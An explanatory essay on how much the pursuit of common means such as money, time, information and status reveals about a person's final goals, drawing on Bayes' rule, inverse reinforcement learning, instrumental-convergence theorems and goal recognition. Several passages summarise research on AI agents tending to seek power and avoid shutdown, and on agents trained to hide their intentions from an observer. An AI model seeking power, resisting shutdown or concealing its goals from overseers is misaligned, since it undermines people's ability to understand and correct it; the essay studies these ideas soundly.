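# What the pursuit of money, time, information and status reveals about a person's final goals

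## Final goals, common means and the inference from action to aim

People want some things for their own sake and many more because they lead to something else. Anyone who infers a person's aims from their choices, whether a friend, an economist or a computer program, has to decide which kind of want explains each choice, and the choice alone often doesn't show which. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a small example. Alice has an AI assistant that learns her likes and dislikes by observing her choices. She chooses vegetables over ice cream.

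Alice may choose vegetables because she doesn't like sweet food and enjoys vegetables more, or because she cares about her health and believes vegetables are better for it, even though she might dislike eating them. Her choice looks the same either way, but the best way to help her depends on the reason. If Alice enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she loves ice cream and is holding back for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream, because with more vegetables she would still be giving up what she loves.

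People want vegetables for only a few purposes, so two explanations cover most cases. Money is useful for almost any purpose, and so, to a degree, are free time, information and status. Someone who works overtime for extra pay may be saving for a boat, a divorce or a sister's operation. The more purposes something serves, the less a person's pursuit of it reveals about which purpose they have in mind. Making this precise requires a few definitions and one rule of probability.

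### Wanting a thing and wanting what it brings

A *final goal*, also called a terminal goal or an end, is something a person wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal*, or means, is something a person wants because it helps to reach something else. The old way to tell them apart is to keep asking why the person wants something. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) quotes David Hume's example of a man who exercises to keep his health, and wants health because sickness is painful. He can give no further reason for hating pain, so avoiding pain is a final goal for him.

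Instrumental goals, unlike final goals, also depend on beliefs about what they will lead to. In Read the Sequences' *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, someone who wants chocolate decides to drive to the supermarket and pockets the car keys. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, the driver takes the keys back out. Nobody has to argue the driver out of wanting the keys, because their only appeal was the belief that they would help get chocolate.

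This test is good but not perfect. A man who wants to give his sister penicillin for her pneumonia would fight to keep it away from her if he thought it would harm her. He would also, in tears, let her die if he somehow knew that saving her would destroy the Earth, yet her life is not merely a means to him. He doesn't care about penicillin that won't cure her, but he still wants her to live even when something more important outweighs that want. A goal is therefore final if the person wants it for its own sake, even if something else could override it.

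Philosophers draw a related distinction between intrinsic value, which things have for their own sake, and extrinsic value, which they have for the sake of something else. This distinction is about what is good, whereas a final goal is about what a person wants, and people can want worthless things for their own sake. Still, philosophers' lists of intrinsic goods are a fair guide to what final goals people might have. One of the longest is William Frankena's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reproduces. It includes pleasure, friendship and beauty. It also includes knowledge, power, freedom, and reputation and esteem, all of which are extremely useful for getting other things.

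A person can therefore want one thing in both ways at once. De Font-Reaulx writes the total value V that a person places on an outcome o as a sum:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is what the outcome is worth to the person in itself. Each Impact term is how much the person believes the outcome changes the prospects of some other outcome x that they care about. If the outcome is a flu vaccination, which hardly anyone enjoys, r(o) is zero. Someone whom flu hits hard will still value it a great deal, and someone already immune will hardly value it at all. A historian who loves knowing things and also needs to know them for work wants knowledge both as an end and as a means, so both parts of the sum are positive. In ordinary circumstances, the historian's behaviour reflects only the total.

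A *common means*, which writers on AI call a convergent instrumental goal, is an instrumental goal that serves very many final goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals. Theorists disagree about the extent to which such means exist and under what conditions, but money, time, information and social standing are the obvious human candidates.

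### How much an observation is worth

Bayes' rule states how an observation should change an opinion. Its most convenient form uses odds, which compare the probabilities of two rival hypotheses:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior odds* are the odds before the observation. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

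Suppose a neighbour goes to either the swimming pool or the library every Saturday morning, and chooses the library three times as often. The prior odds of pool against library are 1 to 3. This Saturday she is carrying a towel. She takes a towel on 80 per cent of pool days and 4 per cent of library days, so the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 4, or 20. The new odds are 20 to 3, which makes the pool about 87 per cent likely.

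Now suppose the observer noticed only that she took her house keys. She takes her keys on 99 per cent of pool days and 99 per cent of library days. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 3.

Taking the keys fits the pool hypothesis better than taking the towel does (99 per cent against 80), but it is no evidence for the pool, because support also depends on how well the action fits the rival hypothesis. *Statistics, Foundations of*, an encyclopedia entry, recounts that the philosopher Ian Hacking named this principle the "law of likelihood" in 1965. Under this law, evidence supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the support.

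The odds form also separates disagreement about the evidence from disagreement about prior odds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains, people with different opinions about a hypothesis can still agree on how strongly it predicts the data, so any remaining difference comes from their prior opinions. When the likelihood ratio is 1, the observation should leave each observer's opinion unchanged, and an observer who feels that it confirmed hers is mistaken.

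### Reward, value and working backwards from behaviour

Machine learning researchers have their own terms for ends and means, which are exact enough to calculate with. For example, a player in a game might stand in a room with a locked door and a key on the floor. Behind the door is a prize worth 10 points, and nothing else in the game scores points.

The *reward* of a state measures how good the state is in itself. Reaching the prize has a reward of 10, and holding the key has a reward of 0. The *value* of a state is the reward the player can expect from that state onwards. Formal models usually count later rewards for somewhat less than immediate ones, and here each step of delay takes off a tenth. A player who holds the key is one step from the prize, so the value of holding the key is 9. A player who has not yet picked up the key is two steps away, so the value of that state is 8.1. Holding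 the key therefore has no reward but nearly as much value as reaching the prize. If the lock jams for good, the reward of holding the key is still 0, but its value falls from 9 to 0, much as the driver had no more use for the car keys once the chocolate was gone.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state or act, and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behaviour and searches for the reward function that would explain it. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes an application that estimated travellers' preferences among routes from 110 million Google Maps trips. It also surveys parallel work by economists, who infer preferences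 from choices to predict, for instance, what people would do under a different car tax.

Goals are hard to infer from behaviour because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. An observer who watches the player pick up the key, and then has to leave, can explain the act equally well by a prize worth 10 points or by a key worth 10 points and no prize. Beliefs add more possibilities. De Font-Reaulx imagines Ben taking a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. An observer who already knows that Ben hates anchovies can make a good guess, but only by using knowledge that the act didn't provide.

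An estimated reward can fit a person's behaviour perfectly and still differ from the true reward. Rawat and Rust show this with a deliberately trivial estimate, which sets the reward of an act in a given situation to the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses it there. In a standard model where choices are partly random, this estimate reproduces the person's behaviour exactly. But it equals the true reward plus the discounted value of the situation the act leads to, minus the value of the situation the person began in. It therefore includes the act's usefulness, when it should measure only how good the act is in itself.

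As long as the game stays the same, nobody would notice the difference between a player who wants the prize and a program that maximises the trivial estimate. If someone leaves the door unlocked, the player walks straight through, but the program still picks up the key first, because people in the old game hardly ever tried the door without it.

### The argument in four steps

With these pieces in place, the reason why the pursuit of money or status reveals so little is short enough to list.

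1. Some means serve nearly every final goal.
2. People will therefore pursue those means with about the same probability whatever their final goals are.
3. An act is evidence for one final goal over another only to the extent that its probability differs between the two.
4. So the pursuit of those means barely separates one final goal from another.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule, and step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3. Step 1 is a claim about the world, and a fairly plausible one for money. Step 2 is the most likely to be wrong, because usefulness to everyone does not quite imply equal pursuit by everyone. Someone who wants to see the stars from a mountain and someone who wants to found a hospital both need money, but they need different amounts and would give up different things to get it. Step 2 is most likely to hold for coarse descriptions of behaviour, such as "she asked for a raise". A finer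 description, such as "she asked for a raise in the month her father fell ill", may well have a likelihood ratio noticeably different from 1.

An essay on the same argument, *Ultimate ends may be easily hidable behind convergent subgoals* (2022), describes a farmer who tills the soil, sows, weeds, sprays against pests and puts up fences. Each act makes an onlooker more confident that the farmer is trying to grow crops, but may not help the onlooker tell whether the farmer will eat the crops or sell them. So a person's actions can be excellent evidence that they are pursuing a certain means, but almost no evidence of what they want it for.

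Growing crops does reveal a little about a farmer's final goals. It is evidence against any goal that crops would defeat. For example, a farmer who wanted above all not to feed a hated regime would leave the field bare if the regime were sure to seize the harvest. How the farmer grows crops can also be evidence. Forty acres of a single cash crop would suggest farming for the market more strongly than a kitchen garden would.

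The four steps also apply when one of the rival hypotheses is that the person wants the means for its own sake. Misers pursue money, but so does nearly everyone else, so an observer who thought misers were rare should think them about as rare after seeing a man chase a bonus.

### What an observer may conclude and what a learning system records

All of this concerns what an observer may reasonably conclude from behaviour. What a learning system records after watching the same behaviour depends on how the system works, and can be very different. For example, a program that has to store one number for each state will do so even where an observer could stay undecided.

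De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu shot to avoid the flu. A program that uses inverse reinforcement learning might naturally infer that being vaccinated is rewarding to her. That would be *promotion*, the error in which a learner mistakes a mere means for a final goal. The program would misdescribe Miriam and have no way to infer that she wants to avoid the flu. Marklund and colleagues study a formal version, *conflation*, in which the learned reward mixes the true reward with the value of states.

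Better evidence does not automatically correct the error. Suppose Alice tells her assistant that she hates vegetables and eats them for her health. An observer would now know why she chooses them, but an assistant that keeps a single score for each food, fitted to her choices, cannot record the reason. Vegetables score high because she keeps choosing them, and their score will still be high when she learns that something she enjoys would be just as good for her.

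## Which means serve almost any end

Political philosophers and AI researchers have both defended the first step of the argument, that some means serve nearly every final goal. The philosophers needed it to decide what a just society should distribute, and the AI researchers to predict how machines with unknown goals would behave.

The philosophical version of this idea comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their class, their talents or even what they want from life. To give them a basis for choosing, he assumes they want *primary goods*, the things he presumes a rational person wants, whatever else that person wants. Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, lists those that nature provides, such as health and intelligence, and those that society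 provides: income and wealth, basic rights and freedoms, opportunities, the powers that come with office, and the "social bases of self-respect". Rawls also holds that it is always rational to want more of these goods rather than less, which is a stronger claim than that everyone wants some.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* summarises the two best-known versions of this idea about AI. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine with almost any goal would try to survive, preserve its goals, improve itself and acquire resources. Bostrom's 2012 list is much the same, with better technology added. He includes something if having it would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

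Money is on both Bostrom's list and Rawls's, as a resource in the first and as income in the second. Information fits Bostrom's list fairly well, since a mind improves partly by knowing more. Status appears only on Rawls's list, and only loosely, as part of what supports self-respect. Neither list names free time, although survival is the most basic way to get more time.

### Counting the options that a path keeps open

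Many of these means are useful because they keep options open, and counting those options can help predict what someone will choose. Suppose the winner of a raffle may take either a bicycle or a voucher for one item from a shop that sells cellos, tents and cameras but no bicycles. An onlooker who knows nothing about the winner thinks each of the four things is equally likely to be the winner's favourite. The winner will take the bicycle only if it is the favourite, so the onlooker should expect the voucher three times in four.

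The winner takes the voucher. This rules out the bicycle as the favourite, and the probability of each remaining candidate rises from a quarter to a third. The likelihood ratio between the cello and the tent is 1, so the onlooker has learned nothing about which of them the winner prefers. If the winner had taken the bicycle, the onlooker would have known for certain that it was the favourite.

A voucher for a bigger shop serves more possible ends, so the onlooker can predict more confidently that the winner will take it, but learns less about the winner's ends from seeing it happen. If the voucher covers 99 of 100 equally likely favourites, the onlooker can be 99 per cent sure that the winner will take it. Seeing the winner do so then raises the probability of each remaining favourite only from 1 per cent to about 1.01 per cent. If the prize is cash that buys any of the hundred, the onlooker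 can be certain of the choice beforehand and learns nothing from it.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of counting into theorems without assuming that every outcome is equally likely to be the favourite. They start from any assignment of rewards to outcomes and examine what happens when the rewards are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a small example from the video game Pac-Man. The player can die to a nearby ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Dying gets the 10 in two of them, and in the other four the player does best by avoiding the ghost. The same count works for any three different numbers, and in this sense most goals favour staying alive.

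People are not perfect maximisers, but the result doesn't require them to be. Turner and Tadepalli show that the tendency holds for any way of deciding that is *retargetable*, meaning roughly that swapping the rewards around can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. A chooser who walks into the ghost whatever the rewards is not retargetable, and strong habits make people a little like that. If someone takes the same bus every day whatever they want that day, the choice also reveals nothing about their ends, but because of habit rather than the options the bus keeps open.

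Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by how well an agent with a randomly drawn goal could expect to do from a given position. If the reward of each outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a position with only one possible outcome scores 1/2, while a free choice between two outcomes scores 2/3, among three 3/4, and among ten 10/11. An eleventh option adds less than 0.01. In this model, another option always helps, but a person who already has plenty has little reason to give up much for one more.

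### Three strengths of convergence

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) gives a more general account that also covers risk. It uses a *decision tree*, which has points where the agent chooses, points where chance decides, and final outcomes at the tips of the branches. Each plan produces a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to each outcome. Each position in the tree gives the agent a set of available lotteries, and a larger set roughly means more power. The agent follows the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

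To represent ignorance about the agent's final goals, Tarsney draws the utilities at random. The draw has to meet only three conditions. It favours no outcome over any other, it rules out no pattern of utilities, and it has zero probability of producing an agent who is indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney then asks how likely such an agent is to choose the more powerful of two positions:

- Power is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other.
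- It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it.
- It is *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

How strong the convergence is depends on how the two positions compare. If the better position offers every lottery that the worse one does, plus variants of each that make any chosen outcome slightly more probable, then convergence is absolute, because every agent who cares about anything gains. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money come close to meeting this condition, while granting that this takes quite a bit of idealisation. The guarantee for free information is weaker, because someone who learns a fact can still act as if they hadn't, so learning never removes a lottery from their options, but it may not add one they want.

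Tarsney is interested in predicting choices, but the three strengths of convergence also matter to an observer who wants to infer a person's final goal from a choice. Under absolute convergence, practically every final goal leads to the same choice, so the choice reveals nothing. Under weak convergence, the choice can be revealing. If a raffle winner can pick a bicycle or a tent and is equally likely to prefer either, an onlooker can't predict the choice but will learn from it which one the winner prefers. Strict convergence covers everything in between, including cases where an act is only slightly more likely than not and still quite revealing.

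Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still be convergent. The proof compares two positions, shown here with ten possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, the agent can favour any one outcome, giving it a probability of 1/4 and the others 1/12 each.

An agent who would be happy with nine of the outcomes and dreads the tenth should take the first position, since it removes that outcome, while the second leaves a 1 in 12 chance of it. An agent who cares about only one outcome should take the second position, where the chance of getting it is 1 in 4 rather than 1 in 9. Whether a random agent is more likely to take the first or the second depends on how common these two kinds of agent are, which Tarsney's three conditions don't determine.

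A graduate choosing between a pensioned office job and drama school may find that neither path gives her more power in general. In that case, an observer can't predict her choice without knowing something about her, and so can learn about her from what she chooses. If she goes to drama school, she probably longs for one particular life more than she fears a bad one.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

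Gallow points out that a thing can be useful to nearly everyone without being worth the trouble of getting. A billion dollars might well help Gallow, but Gallow isn't trying to become a billionaire, because the time it would take is worth more to Gallow than the wealth, and the attempt would probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws the same distinction within Bostrom's definition, between the claim that a thing would help agents achieve their goals (*goal realisation*) and the claim that they would pursue it (*goal pursuit*). Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too.

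This is a serious problem for step 2 of the argument, because pursuit has drawbacks, and what counts as a drawback depends on what the person wants.

Gallow also considers agents whose desires are drawn at random, under slightly different conditions from Tarsney's. In a one-off choice between two acts, the desires are equally likely to favour either act. In some larger decisions, three biases appear: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping the desires one already has, and towards choices that allow more choices later. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the second in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, or even towards staying alive.

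For money, though, the bias towards later choices matters most. The raffle voucher lets its holder choose later between three things, and cash lets its holder choose later between nearly everything in the shops. Gallow's results are therefore consistent with the raffle example, but they undermine the further conclusion that people with unknown ends will probably go to great lengths to get money.

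Random desires are strange, as one of Gallow's examples shows. An agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Because playing leads to more choices later, an agent with random desires may well be more likely to play, other things being equal.

Thorstad also objects to counting states. Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, largely because shutdown is a single state with nothing after it. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents would go there to count sheep. A sensible agent would ignore the number of states in Dreamland because they are all much alike, but then the number of states was never a good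 guide to what agents want.

The raffle has the same weakness. A voucher for a paint shop with a thousand shades of beige offers a thousand options, but hardly any winner would take it over a bicycle. Adding up probabilities instead of counting options fixes this. The sum is the probability that the person's favourite is among the things the path keeps open, which might be 1 in 50 for all thousand beiges together. But the onlooker then has to know something about what people tend to want, which counting was supposed to make unnecessary.

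### People who want less

Rawls's critics raised a similar objection. Rawls holds that people behind the veil want as much as possible of the primary goods. Kis argues that Rawls must therefore assume that nobody's idea of a good life conflicts with having more of them. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Adina Schwartz both objected in 1973 that the primary goods have an individualistic bias. Kis develops the objection using self-respect, which Rawls thinks rests on equal rights and on associations that people freely join to pursue shared interests. Someone who thinks self-respect should rest on tradition, and on belonging to the community they were born into, needs different things from society.

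Kis's hardest case for the claim that money serves almost any end is an ascetic who believes that, with so much misery in the world, the only life worth living is one spent working hard and giving away everything beyond bare subsistence. The philosopher Allen Buchanan had defended primary goods by arguing that people may change their minds about the good life, so it is rational to hold flexible assets, such as wealth, that would also serve their new aims. On this view, the ascetic should save something in case he later becomes a hedonist. Kis replies that saving would stop the ascetic from living by what he now believes.

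Kis also recalls a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates. He wants to give the land to the peasants, but expects that by the time he inherits, he will be too conservative to do it. To leave his older self fewer options, he signs a document now that gives the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent.

The ascetic is less of an exception for an observer who judges aims from behaviour than he is for Rawls. He works very hard for pay, as a miser or a father of five might, and differs from them only in what he does with the money. A monk who has taken a vow of poverty is a real exception, because he seeks no money of his own, though his monastery still needs some. So step 1 is not true of everyone. But few people take such vows, and few ends would lead anyone to do so. A vow of poverty is therefore rather like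 taking the bicycle, and reveals far more about a person than working for wages does.

Most people are somewhere between the monk and the miser, and want money up to a point. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence*, an excerpt from a book by the political philosopher Anthony de Jasay, considers and rejects a reading of Rawls in which a life-plan is like climbing a mountain. Primary goods would then be like climbing boots, and nobody wants two pairs for one climb. De Jasay objects that Rawls's life-plans have many parts that succeed or fail separately, and that people also consume primary goods, so they are never indifferent to having more.

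More money seems to stay useful, because people spend what they have and can usually find another use for more. Some kinds of information are different, since someone who has looked up the time of a train has no reason to look it up again. Even with money, many people stop seeking more at some point, and the sum at which they stop depends partly on what they wanted it for. That sum can therefore reveal more about their goals than the fact that they were earning.

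How many ends money serves also depends on the society. Will Kymlicka, another defender of Rawls, argued that if communal ways of life fail because too few people choose them, their failure does not show that primary goods are biased. Kis answers that a market can displace a communal economy without anyone having chosen that result. He imagines people who live by exchanging gifts. Those with a surplus sell some of it, each expecting the others to keep giving, but so many do this that the gift exchange collapses and everyone has to buy what they need. Money used to serve only some of these people's ends, but now nearly all of them need it, including those who would have preferred the old way of life.

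### Human ends are not random draws

Turner and colleagues, Tarsney and Gallow all use random goals to represent an observer's ignorance of what an agent wants, but real observers are seldom that ignorant. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this about AI. Designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so an observer has some prior information about what the system will aim at.

Observers know enough about people to judge some goals more plausible than others. Thorstad imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber. Mathematically this swap is as good as any other, but it isn't plausible that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder as options would add many more swaps that favour crime, but would hardly make him more likely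 to commit one.

Human ends overlap a lot. Most people want to be healthy, to have friends and to see their children do well, and nearly all of this costs money. An observer can therefore expect, without counting any options, that people will want money. Most people also have scruples like Thorstad's, so the observer can expect them not to rob banks to get it.

Knowing all this gives the observer better prior odds, but it doesn't make the pursuit of money better evidence. In the same way, the neighbour's habits made the library more likely before anyone noticed her keys. Someone who hears that a colleague has asked for a raise, and concludes that he wants to provide for his family, may well be right, but most of the support for that conclusion comes from what people in general want, or from what she already knew about him.

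Even if human ends aren't random, the argument holds only if the act is about equally probable under each end the observer takes seriously. Whether it is depends heavily on how much effort or sacrifice the act takes. Almost anyone will pick up a banknote from an empty pavement, perhaps even a monk, who can put it in the poor box. Most people will ask for a raise if they expect to get it. Far fewer will work seventy hours a week for more money, and those who do probably have different ends from those who don't.

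Tarsney finds a similar pattern with power. Near-absolute power would tempt almost any agent, unless the agent's prospects without it were already very good or the downsides of seeking it were very large. In a world like the present one, even the most powerful people can't hope for that much power. Seeking power is also risky and usually means giving up a quiet private life. Tarsney concludes that convergence may predict rather little about agents in such a world. A run for high office should therefore reveal more about someone's ends than picking up a banknote off the pavement.

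## Calculating how much a common means reveals

An observer can work out how much an act reveals by comparing how probable it would be under each goal the person might have. The numbers in the following example are made up.

Ruth, an electrician, has one of four final goals: to provide for her children, to retire early, to fund a cause, or to be admired. The observer has no reason to favour any of them, so initially gives each a probability of 25 per cent. Her manager offers her overtime on Saturday. The money would help with all four goals, but slightly more with some than with others, so her probability of accepting depends a little on which goal she has.

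| Ruth's final goal | Probability that she accepts | If she accepts | If she refuses | If she accepts, then sets up a trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provide for her children | 0.90 | 27% | 14% | 75% |
| Retire early | 0.85 | 26% | 21% | 9% |
| Fund a cause | 0.80 | 24% | 29% | 8% |
| Be admired | 0.75 | 23% | 36% | 8% |

The third column is each starting probability multiplied by the probability of accepting, then divided by the sum of these products so that the column adds up to 100 per cent. For the children, the product is 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225, and dividing by the sum of 0.825 gives about 27 per cent. An observer who saw Ruth accept and guessed that she was working for her children would be right about 27 times in 100, compared with 25 times in 100 without seeing her choice.

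A refusal changes the probabilities of Ruth's possible goals much more than an acceptance does. She is 2.5 times as likely to refuse if she wants to be admired as if she wants to provide for her children (0.25 against 0.10), but only 1.2 times as likely to accept if she wants to provide for her children as if she wants to be admired (0.90 against 0.75).

Refusing a common means can reveal more about a person's goals than pursuing it, because no probability can exceed 1. If every goal makes the pursuit at least 75 per cent probable, the likelihood ratio between any two goals is at most 1 divided by 0.75, or about 1.33. If every goal makes it at least 95 per cent probable, the limit is about 1.05, so the pursuit barely helps to distinguish the goals. The likelihood ratio for a refusal has no such limit, because a refusal can be rare under one goal and a hundred times rarer under another.

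Suppose Ruth accepts the Saturday overtime, and a month later pays a lawyer to set up a trust, a legal arrangement that holds money for her children. The probability that she would set up the trust is 0.40 if providing for them is her final goal, and 0.05 under each of the other goals, perhaps to save tax. If her answer about Saturday doesn't change these figures, the probability that providing for her children is her final goal is now 75 per cent. The trust alone would have raised it to 73 per cent, so the overtime added about two percentage points.

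### Measuring the uncertainty in bits

*Entropy* measures how uncertain an observer is, using all the probabilities at once:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the *bit*, which is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Four equally likely goals have an entropy of 2 bits, which matches the two yes-or-no questions it takes to pick out one of four things. If Ruth accepts the overtime, the entropy falls to about 1.997 bits, so her answer removes about 0.003 bits. A refusal removes about 0.076 bits, about 23 times as much. After both the overtime and the trust, 1.21 bits remain.

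Before Ruth answers, the observer doesn't know which of these reductions to expect. *Mutual information* is the average reduction, weighted by how probable each answer is. Ruth accepts 82.5 per cent of the time, so the mutual information between her goal and her answer is

0.825 × 0.0033 + 0.175 × 0.0758 ≈ 0.016 bits

A yes-or-no answer can carry up to 1 bit, so this one carries very little. More than four fifths of that comes from refusals, even though they are rare. Watching whether Ruth sets up a trust, with no overtime beforehand, would give 0.12 bits on average. Usually she wouldn't set one up, and the observer would then learn only a little.

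Mutual information is never negative, but a single observation can leave an observer less certain. If Ruth refuses the next overtime after setting up the trust, the observer has reason to doubt that she is working for her children. The probability of that goal drops from 75 to 60 per cent, and the entropy rises from 1.21 to about 1.6 bits.

*Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) calculates the same quantity by comparing what a person with a given goal would do with the average of what they would do across all the goals, which it describes as the person's "habit". Ruth's habit is to accept with a probability of 0.825. If she wants to retire early (0.85) or to fund a cause (0.80), her behavior is almost the same as her habit, and her answers reveal only about 0.003 bits on average. If she wants to provide for her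 children, they reveal about 0.032 bits, and if she wants to be admired, about 0.026. The average of the four is again 0.016.

Strouse and colleagues used mutual information to train a program that knows a goal while a second program has to guess it. In two simple games, rewarding the first program for revealing information helped the second, and penalising it for doing so made the second do worse. When the mutual information is zero, the second program can't do better than chance by watching the first one's actions. People who want to keep their aims private can also choose actions that reveal little about them, and accepting ordinary overtime reveals almost nothing.

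### Two ways for a goal to stay hidden

An observer usually sees a series of events rather than one answer. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines *goal revelation* as the mutual information between a person's goal and the whole sequence of states that follows. It can't exceed either the entropy of the goals at the start or the person's *empowerment*, which is the most influence their actions could have on what happens.

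Revelation measures how well an observer could tell the goals apart, not whether the person succeeds. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrate this with two goals and a control panel that delivers the chosen one nine times in ten. If someone swaps the wires, the user never gets what they wanted, but an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, the same as before. Likewise, if a crooked trustee steals the children's money, Ruth's trust is still as good a clue to her goal.

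Their most useful result here divides what stays hidden into two parts:

uncertainty left = goal-policy aliasing + policy-trajectory ambiguity

*Goal-policy aliasing* is the uncertainty that remains because different goals lead to the same behaviour. If a hundred goals lead to only two observable ways of behaving, for example, watching someone can reveal at most one bit about their goal. *Policy-trajectory ambiguity* is the uncertainty that remains because different ways of behaving can produce the same visible events.

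The division gives very different results for Ruth's overtime and for her trust.

| What the observer watches | Revealed | Hidden by aliasing | Hidden by ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her answer about overtime | 0.016 bits | 0 | 1.984 bits |
| Whether she sets up a trust | 0.120 bits | 1.189 bits | 0.691 bits |

The overtime has no aliasing, because each goal gives a slightly different probability of accepting. All the remaining uncertainty about Ruth's goal is ambiguity, since an acceptance looks the same whichever probability produced it. With the trust, three of the goals give the same probability, 0.05, so an observer who watched any number of such decisions could at best learn whether Ruth is working for her children, which gives 0.811 bits. To distinguish among early retirement, the cause and admiration, the observer would have to watch something else.

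More observation may therefore reduce ambiguity but not aliasing. For a common means, though, the distinction is partly theoretical. If the four probabilities of accepting were all 0.825, the ambiguity in the overtime example would become aliasing, but this would make little difference to an observer who saw only one answer.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 random situations with five possible outcomes. In each, a person wants one of the outcomes and chooses whichever of eight actions makes it most probable. The outcome reveals on average about 0.50 of the 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal. Ambiguity accounts for 1.69 of the remaining bits and aliasing, which occurs in only a third of the situations, for 0.14. We can learn little about money or status from these figures, because each goal in the simulation is itself one of the visible outcomes. When someone pursues a common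 means, the observer sees an earlier step that many goals share.

All these quantities depend on which goals the observer lists and how probable each one seemed beforehand. Suppose the observer splits each of Ruth's goals in two, so that "provide for her children" becomes "pay for their education" and "help them buy a home", and both halves lead to the same behaviour. The initial entropy rises from 2 bits to 3, but the overtime still reveals 0.016 bits, and aliasing hides all of the extra bit. The definition also assumes that a person has one goal throughout the period, whereas Ruth may well want all four things at once.

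### How long a path can hide its destination

Mutual information is an average. An observer might also want to know the worst case, in which a person goes as far as possible before their goal becomes clear. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, call this the *worst-case distinctiveness* of a situation, defined as the length of the longest path that could begin a best plan for either of two different goals.

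One example is an airport hall with one entrance and gates for domestic and international flights on opposite sides at the far end. Passengers can walk four steps up the hall before they have to turn left or right, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. A single barrier just inside the entrance makes them turn at once, which cuts the worst-case distinctiveness to 0 without making anyone's shortest route longer.

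The example assumes that passengers never waste a step. In *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019), the same passengers may waste up to two steps, which raises the worst case from 4 to 6. The single barrier no longer helps, but three barriers bring the worst case back to 0. If a missing sensor hides the first step after the barrier, a passenger who has already turned towards a gate stays unrecognised for one more step.

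*Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2015) proves that allowing people more wasted steps can never reduce the worst case. Some passengers might waste steps because they don't know the way, and others might walk towards the wrong gate on purpose to mislead an observer. The problem remains in recent work. *WoRD* (2026) describes a method for guessing in real time where a moving agent is heading, and notes that the best plans for different goals may begin with a long shared stretch.

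Saving money is a path of this kind. Suppose Ruth saves until she can afford what she wants and then buys it, and that the trust would cost her £60,000, the cause £100,000, a house grand enough to be admired £250,000 and early retirement £400,000. While her savings are under £60,000, she could have any of the four goals. Once they pass £100,000, she must want the house or early retirement, and once they pass £250,000, she must want early retirement. She can therefore save at most £250,000 before her goal is clear, which takes 25 years at £10,000 a year.

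That is the price of the second most expensive goal. Keren and colleagues prove in their 2014 paper that the worst case is never longer than the best plan for that goal. If Ruth's savings pass £400,000, none of the four goals fits, and the observer should suspect that the list is missing a goal.

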